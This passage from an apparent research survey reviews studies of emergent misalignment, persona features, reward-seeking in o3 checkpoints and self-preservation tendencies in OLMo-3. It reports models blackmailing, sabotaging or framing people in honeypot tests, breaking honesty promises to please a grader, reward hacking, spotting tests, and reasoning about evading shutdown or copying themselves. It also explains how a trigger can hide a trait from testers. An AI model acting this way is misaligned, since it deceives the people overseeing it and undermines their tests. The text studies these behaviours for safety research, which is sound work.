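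Bad training data shifted the eight kinds of conduct by an average of 0.23, compared with −0.02 for the matched controls. The effect is broad but uneven, and it is unreliable for any particular model. A tester who finds abusive answers in a model fine-tuned on bad advice has good reason to expect made-up facts and discrimination as well. Deception needs a separate test, because a model's answers to the usual eight questions explain only 28% of the variation in deception.

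## Whether the network or its training text causes the spread

Fine-tuning on bad financial advice can change how a model answers someone who says they are bored. If this spread comes from the way networks learn, similar clusters of values should appear in almost any network. If it comes from the training text, developers could change the clusters by changing the text.

### Three explanations

Suppose all the fine-tuning examples are harmful answers to questions about money. "Give harmful answers" fits them, and so does "give harmful answers about money and good answers otherwise". The second rule requires the network to detect the subject and change its behaviour to match, which may take larger or more precise changes to the weights. According to the first explanation, gradient descent usually finds the general rule because it is easier to reach. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* summarises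 work by Anna Soligo and colleagues, who found evidence for this using measures of efficiency and stability.

The second explanation is that the training text causes the spread. In novels, news reports and forum posts, people who cheat their clients are often callous in other ways too. A model that predicts such text has to learn which traits go together, and may come to represent whole characters. Fine-tuning the model on one of a character's traits could then lead it to show the others.

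The third explanation is that the network represents training examples and test questions in overlapping ways. A question about savings and a remark about boredom are both messages from a user to an assistant, so training that changes the response to one also changes the response to the other.

| Explanation | Which conduct should change | What should alter the spread |
|---|---|---|
| A general change is easier to learn | Whatever uses the same internal computation, even in a network that has never seen human text | Examples or penalties that make the general change costly |
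| Text ties traits together | Other traits of the same kind of character, however remote the subject | Different pretraining text |
| Examples and questions overlap | The same change everywhere, strongest where the overlap is greatest | Test questions that the network represents differently |

All three could be partly true. Overlap can explain how far a change spreads, but not why the change is towards malice instead of, say, clumsiness.

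### A search through 29 schedules

A learning-rate schedule sets the size of the steps throughout a training run. Different schedules take the weights along different paths, and one might lead to a model that gives bad financial advice but behaves well otherwise. The workshop abstract of *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports a test of 29 schedules on one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and one kind of advice, risky financial advice. Some schedules shrank the steps smoothly, while others restarted them or cycled them up and down.

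The researchers looked for pairs of runs in which one fitted the financial advice better and also behaved better elsewhere. Judge models scored harmlessness from 0 to 100. On 24 questions, the better-fitting run led by at most 17 points, but 29 runs make 406 pairs, so the largest gap in such a small test is bound to include a good deal of luck. That lead shrank to 4 points on 200 everyday questions and to 2 points on 320 harmful requests. On the harmful requests, training error and harmlessness correlated at 0.75, so runs that fitted the financial advice better generally behaved worse.

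This is decent evidence that developers can't avoid the spread by adjusting step sizes, at least for this model and this data, but it doesn't show that no narrow solution exists. Every run used the same examples and the same measure of error, which gave a model that misbehaved only about money no advantage over one that misbehaved everywhere. The researchers acknowledge that the runs may all have reached the same solution, or different solutions that all cause the spread.

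In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice and compared the rate of unsafe answers in the training subject with the rate in other subjects. They converted each rate to a position on a normal curve, so that 16% becomes −1, 50% becomes 0 and 98% becomes 2. On this scale, the points for different models and training settings lay close to one straight line for each pair of subjects. Changing the learning rate, weight decay or length of training mostly moved a model along the line, so runs with less spread to other subjects had mainly learned less of the unsafe behaviour in the training subject.

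The slope depended on which layers were trained. For medical and do-it-yourself (DIY) advice, it was 0.63 when only the first three layers were trained and 0.37 when only the last three were. Suppose that in both cases 16% of DIY answers are unsafe when half of the medical answers are. Once 98% of the medical answers are unsafe, the first slope implies that 60% of DIY answers are too, and the second implies 40%. A narrower solution was therefore available, although it still spread well beyond medicine. With sycophancy, the choice of layers made little difference, and the trait spread almost completely in either case.

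Falcon Mamba, one of the five models, isn't a transformer, so it should have followed a different line if the spread came from some peculiarity of transformers. But all five models learned by gradient descent from text that people wrote, so their similarity doesn't show whether the network or its training text causes the spread.

### What the model's activity predicts

Fine-tuning that causes misalignment doesn't seem to simply undo the training that turned a pretrained model into a polite assistant. If it did, the misaligned model's answers should resemble those of the pretrained model. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports a correlation of only about 0.3 between the two models' scores across questions, which accounts for 9% of the variation. When a user complained about her husband, the pretrained version of one coding model averaged 68 for harmlessness, and the version fine-tuned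 on insecure code averaged 94. When asked for its wish, the pretrained version scored 90 and the fine-tuned one 78. The comparison is rough because pretrained models need a different prompt format.

The network's internal activity before fine-tuning was a better predictor. The researchers recorded the activity that each test question produced and measured its strength along 150 random directions. A formula based on these measurements predicted how harmless the fine-tuned model's answers would be, explaining between 20% and 50% of the variation on questions left out of the fitting. Activity from the pretrained model worked about as well as activity from the finished assistant, so pretraining had already determined much of what made some questions more vulnerable than others.

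Some questions leave more room for a harmful answer than others. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) had a model rate how much room each question left, before it saw any answers. Questions with more room drew more misaligned answers after fine-tuning. A formula could therefore predict misaligned answers well by detecting open-ended questions about risky choices, without explaining why bad conduct spreads.

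A measure of overlap gives more direct support to the third explanation. The study with the 29 schedules identified the 16 main directions in which activity varied across the training questions, then measured how much of each test question's activity lay along them. In the middle layer, this overlap explained 73% of the variation in how closely the later change on a test question matched the changes on the training questions. Overlap with 16 random directions explained only 5%. In the last layer, overlap with the main directions explained about 30%.

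Askin and colleagues also found that the task mattered more than the subject in how misbehaviour spread. They built 12 datasets by combining three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). A model trained to give bad medical tutoring typically misbehaved most when tutoring, whatever the subject. Misbehaviour also spread strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both involve telling people what to do.

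### An invented language with two answers to every question

Researchers can't easily vary everything a large language model is trained on, so Askin and colleagues invented a language and trained small models on it from scratch. The language's basic units are "steps". Each step stands for an idea and can appear as several different short strings of tokens, and the models are given only the strings.

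A domain is a set of 16 steps, with probabilities for which step follows which. A program writes each question by sampling a sequence of three to six steps from a domain and putting a task label at the front. The task determines which of those steps belong in the answer, and every task has two variants. In an easy task, the answer is the last step in the question for variant 1 and the first step for variant 2. In a hard task, the answer for variant 1 lists all the steps in the question that belong to a hidden set, and the answer for variant 2 lists the rest. The researchers call variant 1 aligned and variant 2 misaligned, but neither is better in itself.

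They pretrained most of the models on a mixture of both variants and one on variant 2 alone. They then trained every model to give variant 1 in every domain and task. Finally, they fine-tuned each one for a few steps on variant 2 in one task and one domain.

The equivalent of bad conduct spread widely in one experiment with five domains and six tasks. The trained task was to pick either the first step that appeared only once (variant 1) or the first that appeared more than once (variant 2). Ten training steps in one domain raised the rate of variant 2 on the trained task by 84 to 93 percentage points in all five domains, including one that had almost nothing in common with the training domain. The rate rose by 59 to 78 points on a task about the most and least frequent steps, but hardly changed on a task about majorities.

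Text in this language contains no villains. The program also picked the variant separately for each pretraining example, so pretraining didn't link variant 2 in one task to variant 2 in another. The result is therefore good evidence that networks can spread a change without human text. It isn't conclusive about the spread between tasks, because the second stage of training taught variant 1 in all of them together. The model may have learned a switch shared by all the tasks at that stage, which fine-tuning then reversed.

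In another experiment, the researchers varied how often variant 2 appeared in pretraining, from 32.5% of examples to 100%. They fine-tuned on one of 96 domain-task combinations and measured the rate of variant 2 in the others. Relative spread is that rate divided by the rate in the trained combination.

| Task used in fine-tuning | Variant 2 in pretraining | Variant 2 in other combinations | Relative spread |
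|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 32.5% to 100% | 15% to 18% | 0.27 to 0.31 |
| Hard | 32.5% | about 7% | about 0.20 |
| Hard | 100% | about 15% | about 0.37 |

For the hard task, these figures imply that the rate in the trained combination rose only from about 35% to about 41%, while the rate elsewhere doubled. Askin and colleagues suggest that a model must be trained often on variant 2 of a hard task before it forms a representation that works in many domains, whereas the easy task doesn't require this.

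The rates seem to include variant-2 answers the models already gave before the final fine-tuning, and a model pretrained only on variant 2 may give more of those. That probably doesn't explain the whole rise, since both tasks used models with the same pretraining and the rate for the easy task stayed flat. But the experiment used only four small models. It also varied how common variant 2 was, not which behaviours went together, so it tests only part of the second explanation.

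### Characters inside the model

The best-known evidence for the second explanation comes from OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). The team trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activity while the model processed pretraining text. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's activity down into a small number of recognisable features at a time. The team then looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice, and tested whether adding or subtracting those features changed the model's answers.

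The strongest feature, labeled "toxic persona", responded most in ordinary text to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced harmful answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed such answers. It also became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, a level at which the usual test questions did not yet reveal any problem.

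Wang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model, o3-mini, for bad answers. The misconduct still spread, even though a reward carries far less information than a written example. Some of the resulting models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning, which suggests that training drew on a character the model had already learned.

There was more than one such character. Several other features were related to sarcasm, and each dataset activated a different mixture of features. Insecure code activated the most distinctive mixture, which fits the finding that the internal directions for insecure code and bad medical advice are nearly unrelated.

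If these characters come from text, fine-tuning on that text might bring them out. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested this on open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Strengthening one feature of Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. The researchers searched a million web pages for those that most activated such features and found many stories about villains and domination.

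But fine-tuning on those pages, even when they were reformatted as answers to questions, mostly made the models incoherent. Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers at most 4.6% of the time, and nearly a third of its answers in that run made little sense. After fine-tuning on new questions and answers that another model wrote from the same pages, it gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time and far fewer incoherent ones. With questions and answers based on random pages, the misalignment rate was 4.0%. The villainous content and its form evidently both contributed. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing character to the role of assistant, which a story about a villain doesn't do.

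It was unclear whether the question-and-answer format or the model-written style was responsible. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* suggests that the model-written style isn't necessary, because human-written answers about chemistry from a question-and-answer website did cause broad misalignment. Downvoted answers caused more of it than upvoted ones, but even the upvoted answers caused some, so part of the effect came from something other than bad content.

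### Old bird names and the number of states

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) generalize from these findings. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant. On their account, we can predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give that response. Someone who slips security flaws into a client's code is more likely to be malicious than someone who writes the same flaws because they were asked to.

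Their most striking example is an experiment on "weird generalization" that Betley and colleagues published in December 2025. A model fine-tuned on archaic bird names gave 38 as the number of US states, which was correct from 1876 to 1889. The fine-tuning had apparently led the model to portray the Assistant as living in the nineteenth century.

For example, suppose the odds are initially a million to one that the Assistant is modern, and that a nineteenth-century writer is ten times as likely as a modern one to use each archaic name. After six names the odds are even, and after twelve they are a million to one that the Assistant is from the nineteenth century. But a modern assistant that likes old bird names would fit the examples equally well. If that character started out more probable than the nineteenth-century one, it would stay more probable no matter how many names the model saw.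 The account therefore needs a prior over characters, much as the Boolean experiments needed a prior over functions.

The bird-name result is hard to explain without the training text, because only historical writing connects those names with the number 38. A preference for general rules might lead a model to use old names for everything, and overlap might spread a change from answers about birds to answers about geography, but neither would produce that number.

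Other traits spread without any connection that a reader could find. In subliminal learning, a "student" model picks up traits from a "teacher" model's harmless output. For example, students trained on number sequences from a teacher that preferred owls came to prefer them too. After Askin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a misaligned teacher's answers to mathematics problems, its average misalignment rate was 25.6%, compared with 6.7% for the original model. Imagining what sort of character would write those numbers or solutions does little to explain these results. In the original experiments, the teacher and student started from the same weights, which suggests that the connection was in the network, although later work reports some transfer between different models.

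Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. It is also easier to apply after the fact than to use for prediction. Insecure code could come from someone malicious, sarcastic or incompetent, and these characters would behave differently in other situations, so a useful prediction has to specify which of them the training will select.

### Examples that confine a trait

If a trait spreads because nothing in the data marks its limits, examples of the opposite behavior should confine it. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes a surprising case of this. The researchers attached a trigger, such as a particular prompt, to examples with an unwanted trait. Training on these examples alone had little or no effect. When clean examples without the trigger were added, the model began to show the trait when the trigger was present. The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely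 matched the triggered ones in task and format. With a training set of fixed size, the effect nearly disappeared if all the examples were clean or all had the trigger and the trait.

The paper offers a simple regression model as a possible explanation, and a small calculation shows how contrast can have this effect. Suppose a network's tendency to show the trait on the poisoned examples is 3a + b, where a is the weight on the task and format, b is the weight on the trigger, and both start at zero. The 3 means that the network responds three times as strongly to the task and format as to the trigger. Gradient descent therefore raises a three times as fast as b and stops when 3a + b = 1, which gives a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. On a new task with the trigger, the tendency is only 0.1, because training tied most of the trait to the original task and format. Clean examples share that task and format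 but have neither the trigger nor the trait, so including them in training adds the requirement that 3a = 0. The solution is then a = 0 and b = 1, so the trait appears at full strength when the trigger is present, even on a new task, and doesn't appear otherwise.

Contrast can thus make a trait both narrower and more dangerous, because testers who don't know the trigger would see only good behavior.

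The context of training affects how far a trait spreads, even without contrasting examples. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 120 models, covering two base models, four traits and 15 system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before a conversation. One trait was a habit of mentioning goblins. When models learned it under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread to most other prompts, but when they learned it under some unusual prompts, it stayed confined to the training prompt. The researchers measured narrowness as a trait's rate under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts. Narrowness correlated with how far the training prompt moved the model's activity from its default state, at 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B.

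An intervention by Zhao and colleagues supports a causal link. They first trained a model to respond to a "playful" prompt as it would by default, which brought the playful and default states closer together. When they then taught it sycophancy under the playful prompt, narrowness was 5.6 points, compared with 26.0 without the first stage. They interpret the default state as a character that all the others share, but their measure of each state is just the model's average activity under that prompt, so the results fit the overlap explanation equally well.

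They also added a penalty for departing from a reference character's responses. In reinforcement learning, this cut reward hacking (cheating to earn reward) from between 42% and 55% to at most 0.2%, while keeping the gains in accuracy. Both this penalty and the clean examples discourage the general change during training, whereas ordinary narrow data doesn't.

### What survives of the untrained network's bias

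The calculation for the trigger also suggests how an untrained network's bias combines with pretraining. Suppose a network represents a harmful character with a feature of strength 3, and "this question is about money" with a feature of strength 1. Each feature's share of the change grows with the square of its strength, so fine-tuning on bad financial advice would make 90% of its change through the character. Gradient descent also relies on strong features in an untrained network, but pretraining determines which features are strong.

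Some results about random networks therefore apply to fine-tuning better than others. The function prior of random weights is a poor guide, because fine-tuning starts from a pretrained network. A fine-tuned network should still tend to treat inputs alike when the pretrained model represents them similarly. The wide-network theory might even describe fine-tuning better than it describes pretraining, since a short fine-tuning run changes the hidden layers much less.

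On the present evidence, the network's bias explains why a change spreads at all, and pretraining largely explains what else changes with it. The evidence for the network's role comes mainly from the invented language, and the evidence for pretraining's role mainly from the bird names and the persona features. Neither explanation can be used to reliably predict how a particular model will change.

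A better test would change which traits go together in pretraining. Askin and colleagues point out that such controlled pretraining would be prohibitively expensive for large language models, but it would be cheap with their invented language. Researchers could divide the pretraining text among imaginary authors and make two versions. In the first, each author would use one variant in every task. In the second, every author would mix the variants at random. If the effect of fine-tuning on variant 2 in one task then spread further to other tasks in the first version, the text would have caused the difference. To find out how much of the remaining spread came from the network, researchers would also have to skip the stage that teaches variant 1 in every task at once.

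## Training for good conduct and training for reward

Fine-tuning a model on bad advice can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Researchers at Anthropic have found that training on good advice can also spread good conduct, but that most of the obvious ways of training for good conduct spread it poorly.

### Learning from other people's dilemmas

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude models from misbehaving in honeypots, fictional scenarios that give a model a tempting chance to do wrong. In one, the model learns from a company's emails that an employee is about to wipe it and is having an affair, so it can blackmail him. In another it can sabotage research, and in a third it can frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs across the three.

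The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 conversations in which an assistant faced a similar temptation and didn't give in, but the rate fell only to 15%. They then generated new answers with extra instructions in the system prompt, such as to think carefully about an AI's role and to oppose deception, and removed those instructions before training. Training on the new answers, which contained more reasoning about ethics, lowered the rate much further.

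In a third dataset, the user faces the dilemma instead of the assistant, such as whether to break a norm to reach a reasonable goal, and the assistant only gives advice.

| Training data | Tokens | Misconduct in honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None (original Claude Sonnet 4) | – | 22% |
| Similar honeypots, good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar honeypots, good actions with ethical reasoning | 29 million | about 3% |
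| The same, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data thus matched the largest honeypot set with one twenty-eighth of the text. It also led to better results on an automated audit that covers a wider range of misconduct. Training on honeypots lowered the honeypot scores without reducing misconduct in the audits. This harms testing, because the honeypots stop revealing a problem that is still there. Anthropic had used honeypot data to train Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model's blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods.

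Another result makes it harder to conclude that distant training data generalizes better. As the last step in making the advice data, Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, and rewrote the answer to fit. Without this step, advice training left the misconduct rate at 19%, hardly better than no training. These unrevised answers came from a model with added instructions. The honeypot answers were made that way too, and training on them brought the rate down to 3%. So when the answers were made in roughly the same way, training on data close to the test did better on the test, although the honeypot set was also about ten times larger. The rewriting made the advice data effective, and Kutasov and colleagues don't report trying it on the honeypots.

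Rewriting an answer to fit a constitution changes its reasons, its tone and probably its recommendations, so the experiment can't show that the reasons alone were responsible. It is still striking that training on advice changed the model's own behavior, because "Give users ethical advice" is a simple rule that fits all the advice data and implies nothing about what the model does when someone threatens to wipe it. The network must have represented advising someone else and acting for itself as similar, at least where the answers dwelt on principles. The reported rate is an average of blackmail, sabotage and framing, so we can't tell whether all three declined together.

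### Documents and stories

The same researchers tried a less direct method, synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on invented articles, essays or stories instead of conversations. They used documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Training on a large set of both lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

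Kutasov and colleagues think that when a model's safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model falls back on the expectations it formed from pretraining text. A honeypot resembles the start of a thriller, and AIs in thrillers often betray their makers. Training on stories in which AIs behave well changes that expectation. This effect fits the persona account of how traits spread.

A model might also learn to recite its constitution without following it. The experimental models that recalled more of the constitution also gave better answers to open questions and blackmailed less. This is some evidence against mere recitation, but the models were trained on different amounts of text, and more text could have improved recall and conduct separately. When the team put versions of a smaller Claude model through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, the versions already trained on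 the documents kept their advantage.

### Why good conduct often stays narrow

In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its conduct only in narrow contexts. Most of what Kutasov and his colleagues tried in *Teaching Claude Why* fits this claim, though their best result seems to contradict it. Nearly all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of chat, and it didn't carry over to tasks where the model used tools. Training on good actions in honeypots barely worked even in other honeypots. The team found its best dataset by testing many variants, so the result shows what a careful search can achieve but is little evidence of what training usually does.

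This may be partly because training improves a character that the model doesn't always play. Claude Sonnet 4 was more likely to sabotage research when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Models trained on the constitution also gave different answers about what "Claude" believes and what "you" believe, and Claude Opus 4.5 still showed this gap.

Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it acts as Claude and 50% of the time otherwise. If it acts as Claude in 95% of chats but only 60% of tasks with tools, it will misbehave in about 3% of the chats and 21% of the tasks. Making the character perfect would lower the rate for tasks only to 20%. On this interpretation, Claude's values could be tightly clustered but affect its conduct in only some situations, and developers would gain more by extending the character to new situations than by improving it. Another of the team's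 results is consistent with this. Adding tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to ordinary chat training made the honeypot scores improve faster, even though the model never needed the tools.

Good conduct spreads more easily in some models than in others, as bad conduct did in the insecure-code experiments. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to reward traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction, and found broad improvements on alignment tests. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated this on open models with their own data. In GPT-OSS-20B, 100 training steps improved conduct in subjects outside the training data and made the model harder to corrupt with prompts that assign it a bad persona. Two other models improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their data wasn't good enough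 for those models and that newer models have less room to improve.

### Doing what the grader rewards

In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's output. A model that tries to do what the developers want and a model that tries to do what the grader rewards will behave the same way whenever the grader is right. Training on written examples doesn't have this ambiguity to the same degree. The CoinRun agents faced a similar ambiguity between reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. But a grader is present in every reinforcement learning environment, so seeking the grader's reward could account for almost everything a model learns.

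*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two motives by changing what a model believes about its grader. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty, and the other reversed these preferences. They used fine-tuning instead of putting this information in the prompt because models tend to recognise such a prompt as a test. In one case, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

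Both copies then took a test in which the model has made an explicit promise of honesty and can complete a coding task only by breaking it. The researchers used an early and a late checkpoint from the training of OpenAI's o3, in a run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Each percentage comes from about 300 attempts:

| Checkpoint | Breaks promise if the grader rewards completion | Breaks promise if the grader rewards honesty | Gap in points |
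|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

A model that followed the leadership would have a negative gap, since the leadership always wants the opposite of what the grader rewards. The late checkpoint's honesty depended almost entirely on what it believed about the grader. Before reading any documents, it had broken the promise about as often as in the 87% condition. The early checkpoint broke fewer promises after reading either set of documents, probably because all of them drew attention to honesty, so the gap is more informative than either rate alone.

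The researchers did the same with three trivial habits in code, such as using double quotation marks, on 14 coding tests. On average, the late checkpoints followed the grader more than the early ones did, though the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. When the documents instead described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and developers, the gap between the weight given to each changed little during training. This is some evidence that the late checkpoints hadn't simply become better at absorbing documents, but it isn't decisive, because a model that gives users and developers equal weight will show no gap however well it absorbs documents.

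Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. Versions of gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

Using quotation marks correctly and keeping promises have nothing in common except that a grader might care about both. If a model does both to please the grader, the two behaviors will be correlated, but comparing their meanings wouldn't reveal why. Behaviors linked in this way are also unusually easy to change. A new belief about the grader can take a model from being honest nearly always to being honest seldom, without any further reward or punishment for honesty itself.

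The o3 checkpoints are not the model that OpenAI released, and the result may not hold for other developers' models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks such as whether a mathematical answer is correct.

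### Why varied training may favour general motives

Whether reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking may depend on how varied the training is. *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) summarises the reasoning that a reward makes the model better at the behaviour that earned it and strengthens the motive behind that behaviour at the expense of rival motives. Both changes carry over more to tasks that are more similar. All of the training strengthens a motive that produces rewarded behaviour in every task, while a motive that works in only one kind of task is strengthened only by training on that kind.

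The essay *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model and concludes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, even if reward-seeking thoughts are very rare at the start, enough diversity lets them dominate by the end. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can compare them. The team tested it on several reinforcement learning pipelines. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments.

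A small example, much simpler than either model, illustrates the prediction. Suppose a training run has 24 rounds, each spent on one kind of task. Each kind has its own useful habit, such as checking the units in physics problems. All kinds also share one motive, working out what the grader wants, which takes more effort and so earns slightly less reward. On any task, the model acts on either the habit for that kind of task or the shared motive, with probabilities proportional to their weights. Each habit starts with a weight of 1, and the shared motive starts with 0.01. Each round doubles the weight of the habit for that kind of task and multiplies the weight of the shared motive by 1.5.

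After 24 rounds, the shared motive has a weight of 0.01 × 1.5²⁴, or about 168, however the rounds are divided. The habits do depend on the division:

| Kinds of task | Rounds for each kind | Final weight of each habit | Chance of acting on the shared motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 16,777,216 | 0.001% |
| 2 | 12 | 4,096 | 4% |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 72% |
| 12 | 2 | 4 | 98% |

The shared motive earns less reward than the habit in every round, yet it becomes more likely than the habit once there are four kinds of task. If its starting probability is 0.001 instead of 0.01, its probability with four kinds is only 21%, and it needs six kinds to exceed 50%.

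The example leaves out at least two important things. First, if the network treats two kinds of task as similar, one habit will serve both, so they count as a single kind. Variety therefore depends on how the network represents the tasks, as in the wide-network theory. Second, real training strengthens a motive only when the model acts on it, so a rare motive may never be strengthened. In Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, motives that are already common can grow at the expense of others, which makes the state of the model before reinforcement learning important.

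The same arithmetic applies to motives that don't involve a grader. "Do what the user would want" also works in almost every task, so variety should strengthen it too. This may be why Kutasov's team found that more varied safety training improved conduct, even though a very similar argument predicts that variety encourages reward-seeking. Variety favors both motives over the narrow habits, and which of the two prevails depends on how common each was beforehand and how often the grader is wrong.

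Suppose the wanted motive starts out 100 times as strong as the motive of pleasing the grader. Each round multiplies both by 1.5, unless the grader mistakenly rewards a bad answer, in which case only the grader-pleasing motive grows. The wanted motive is still slightly stronger after 11 such mistakes but weaker after 12, no matter how many sound rounds come in between. If one round in 50 contains a mistake, that takes about 600 rounds. Good character training before reinforcement learning provides a head start, but a flawed grader can eventually erase it. Kutasov and colleagues similarly don't expect their own methods to prevent cheating in environments that reward it.

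### Self-preservation and similar tendencies in OLMo-3

The pursuit of power is another motive that could serve many tasks. If the instrumental convergence thesis is right, training a model to achieve goals might make it seek survival and resources. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested for this in 16 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B-Think, from the same model family that vigji used. Each checkpoint answered 76 questions about six kinds of conduct: evading shutdown, hacking computers, copying itself, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned and deceiving people. GPT-4o judged whether each answer contained reasoning of this kind.

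| Stage of training | Answers with such reasoning |
|---|---|
| After fine-tuning on examples | 25.0% |
| After training on preferences between answers | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Step 600 | 31.6% |
| Step 800 | 22.4% |
| Step 1,375 | 17.1% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

Much of the early rise happened before reinforcement learning began. The peak at step 200 is also doubtful, since the rate was 34.2% at step 175 and a second judge model agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of the answers at the peak. The evidence for the later decline is stronger. Between the first row and the last, the model stopped producing such reasoning on 13 questions and started on only 3. The rate for a larger model from the same family fell from 35.5% to 22.4% between the same two stages.

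A decline makes sense if the rewards come from checking mathematics and code, where staying switched on or acquiring resources earns nothing. But the researchers cut off answers at 1,024 tokens, which may have contributed. If later checkpoints reasoned for longer, the judge may have seen more unfinished answers.

Alparslan and colleagues report one combined rate for all six kinds of conduct, so their study doesn't show whether the tendencies rise and fall together. The number of questions that drew such reasoning fell from 35 at the peak to 9 in the final model, a net drop of 26. If each kind has about 13 questions, at least two kinds must have declined, but the other four might not have changed. Separate rates for each kind at the same 16 checkpoints would show whether they move together and would require no new training.

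### Two clusters with the same test scores

A model trained by reinforcement learning could therefore have a coherent set of good tendencies for either of two reasons. It might follow a principle that its developers wanted, or it might do whatever it thinks its grader rewards. The two differ only in some situations:

| Situation | Model that values honesty | Model that pleases the grader |
|---|---|---|
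| The grader rewards honesty | Honest | Honest |
| The grader rewards finishing the task at any cost | Honest | Breaks promises |
| The grader can't tell a true answer from a plausible one | Gives the true answer | Gives whichever is easier |
| The model believes there is no grader | Honest | Hard to predict |

Most alignment tests belong in the first row. A table of correlations like the one from Petrova and Burden's 24 models can't distinguish these two kinds of model, and a skilled reward-seeker might produce the strongest correlations, because it would do well on everything it recognised as a test. This also limits the encouraging result from advice training, since a low blackmail rate could mean that Claude has learned a principle or that it has learned what Anthropic's graders approve of. The second explanation is less likely than it would be after heavy reinforcement learning, because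 the method was fine-tuning on written answers. Researchers could check by giving the trained model documents describing a grader that rewards blackmail.

A single model may seek reward on some inputs and not on others, so Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of inputs. For example, a model might follow ordinary habits of helpfulness in chat and think about graders only in coding tasks that resemble its training. A tester who found that model honest in conversation would learn little about whether it keeps its promises when writing code.
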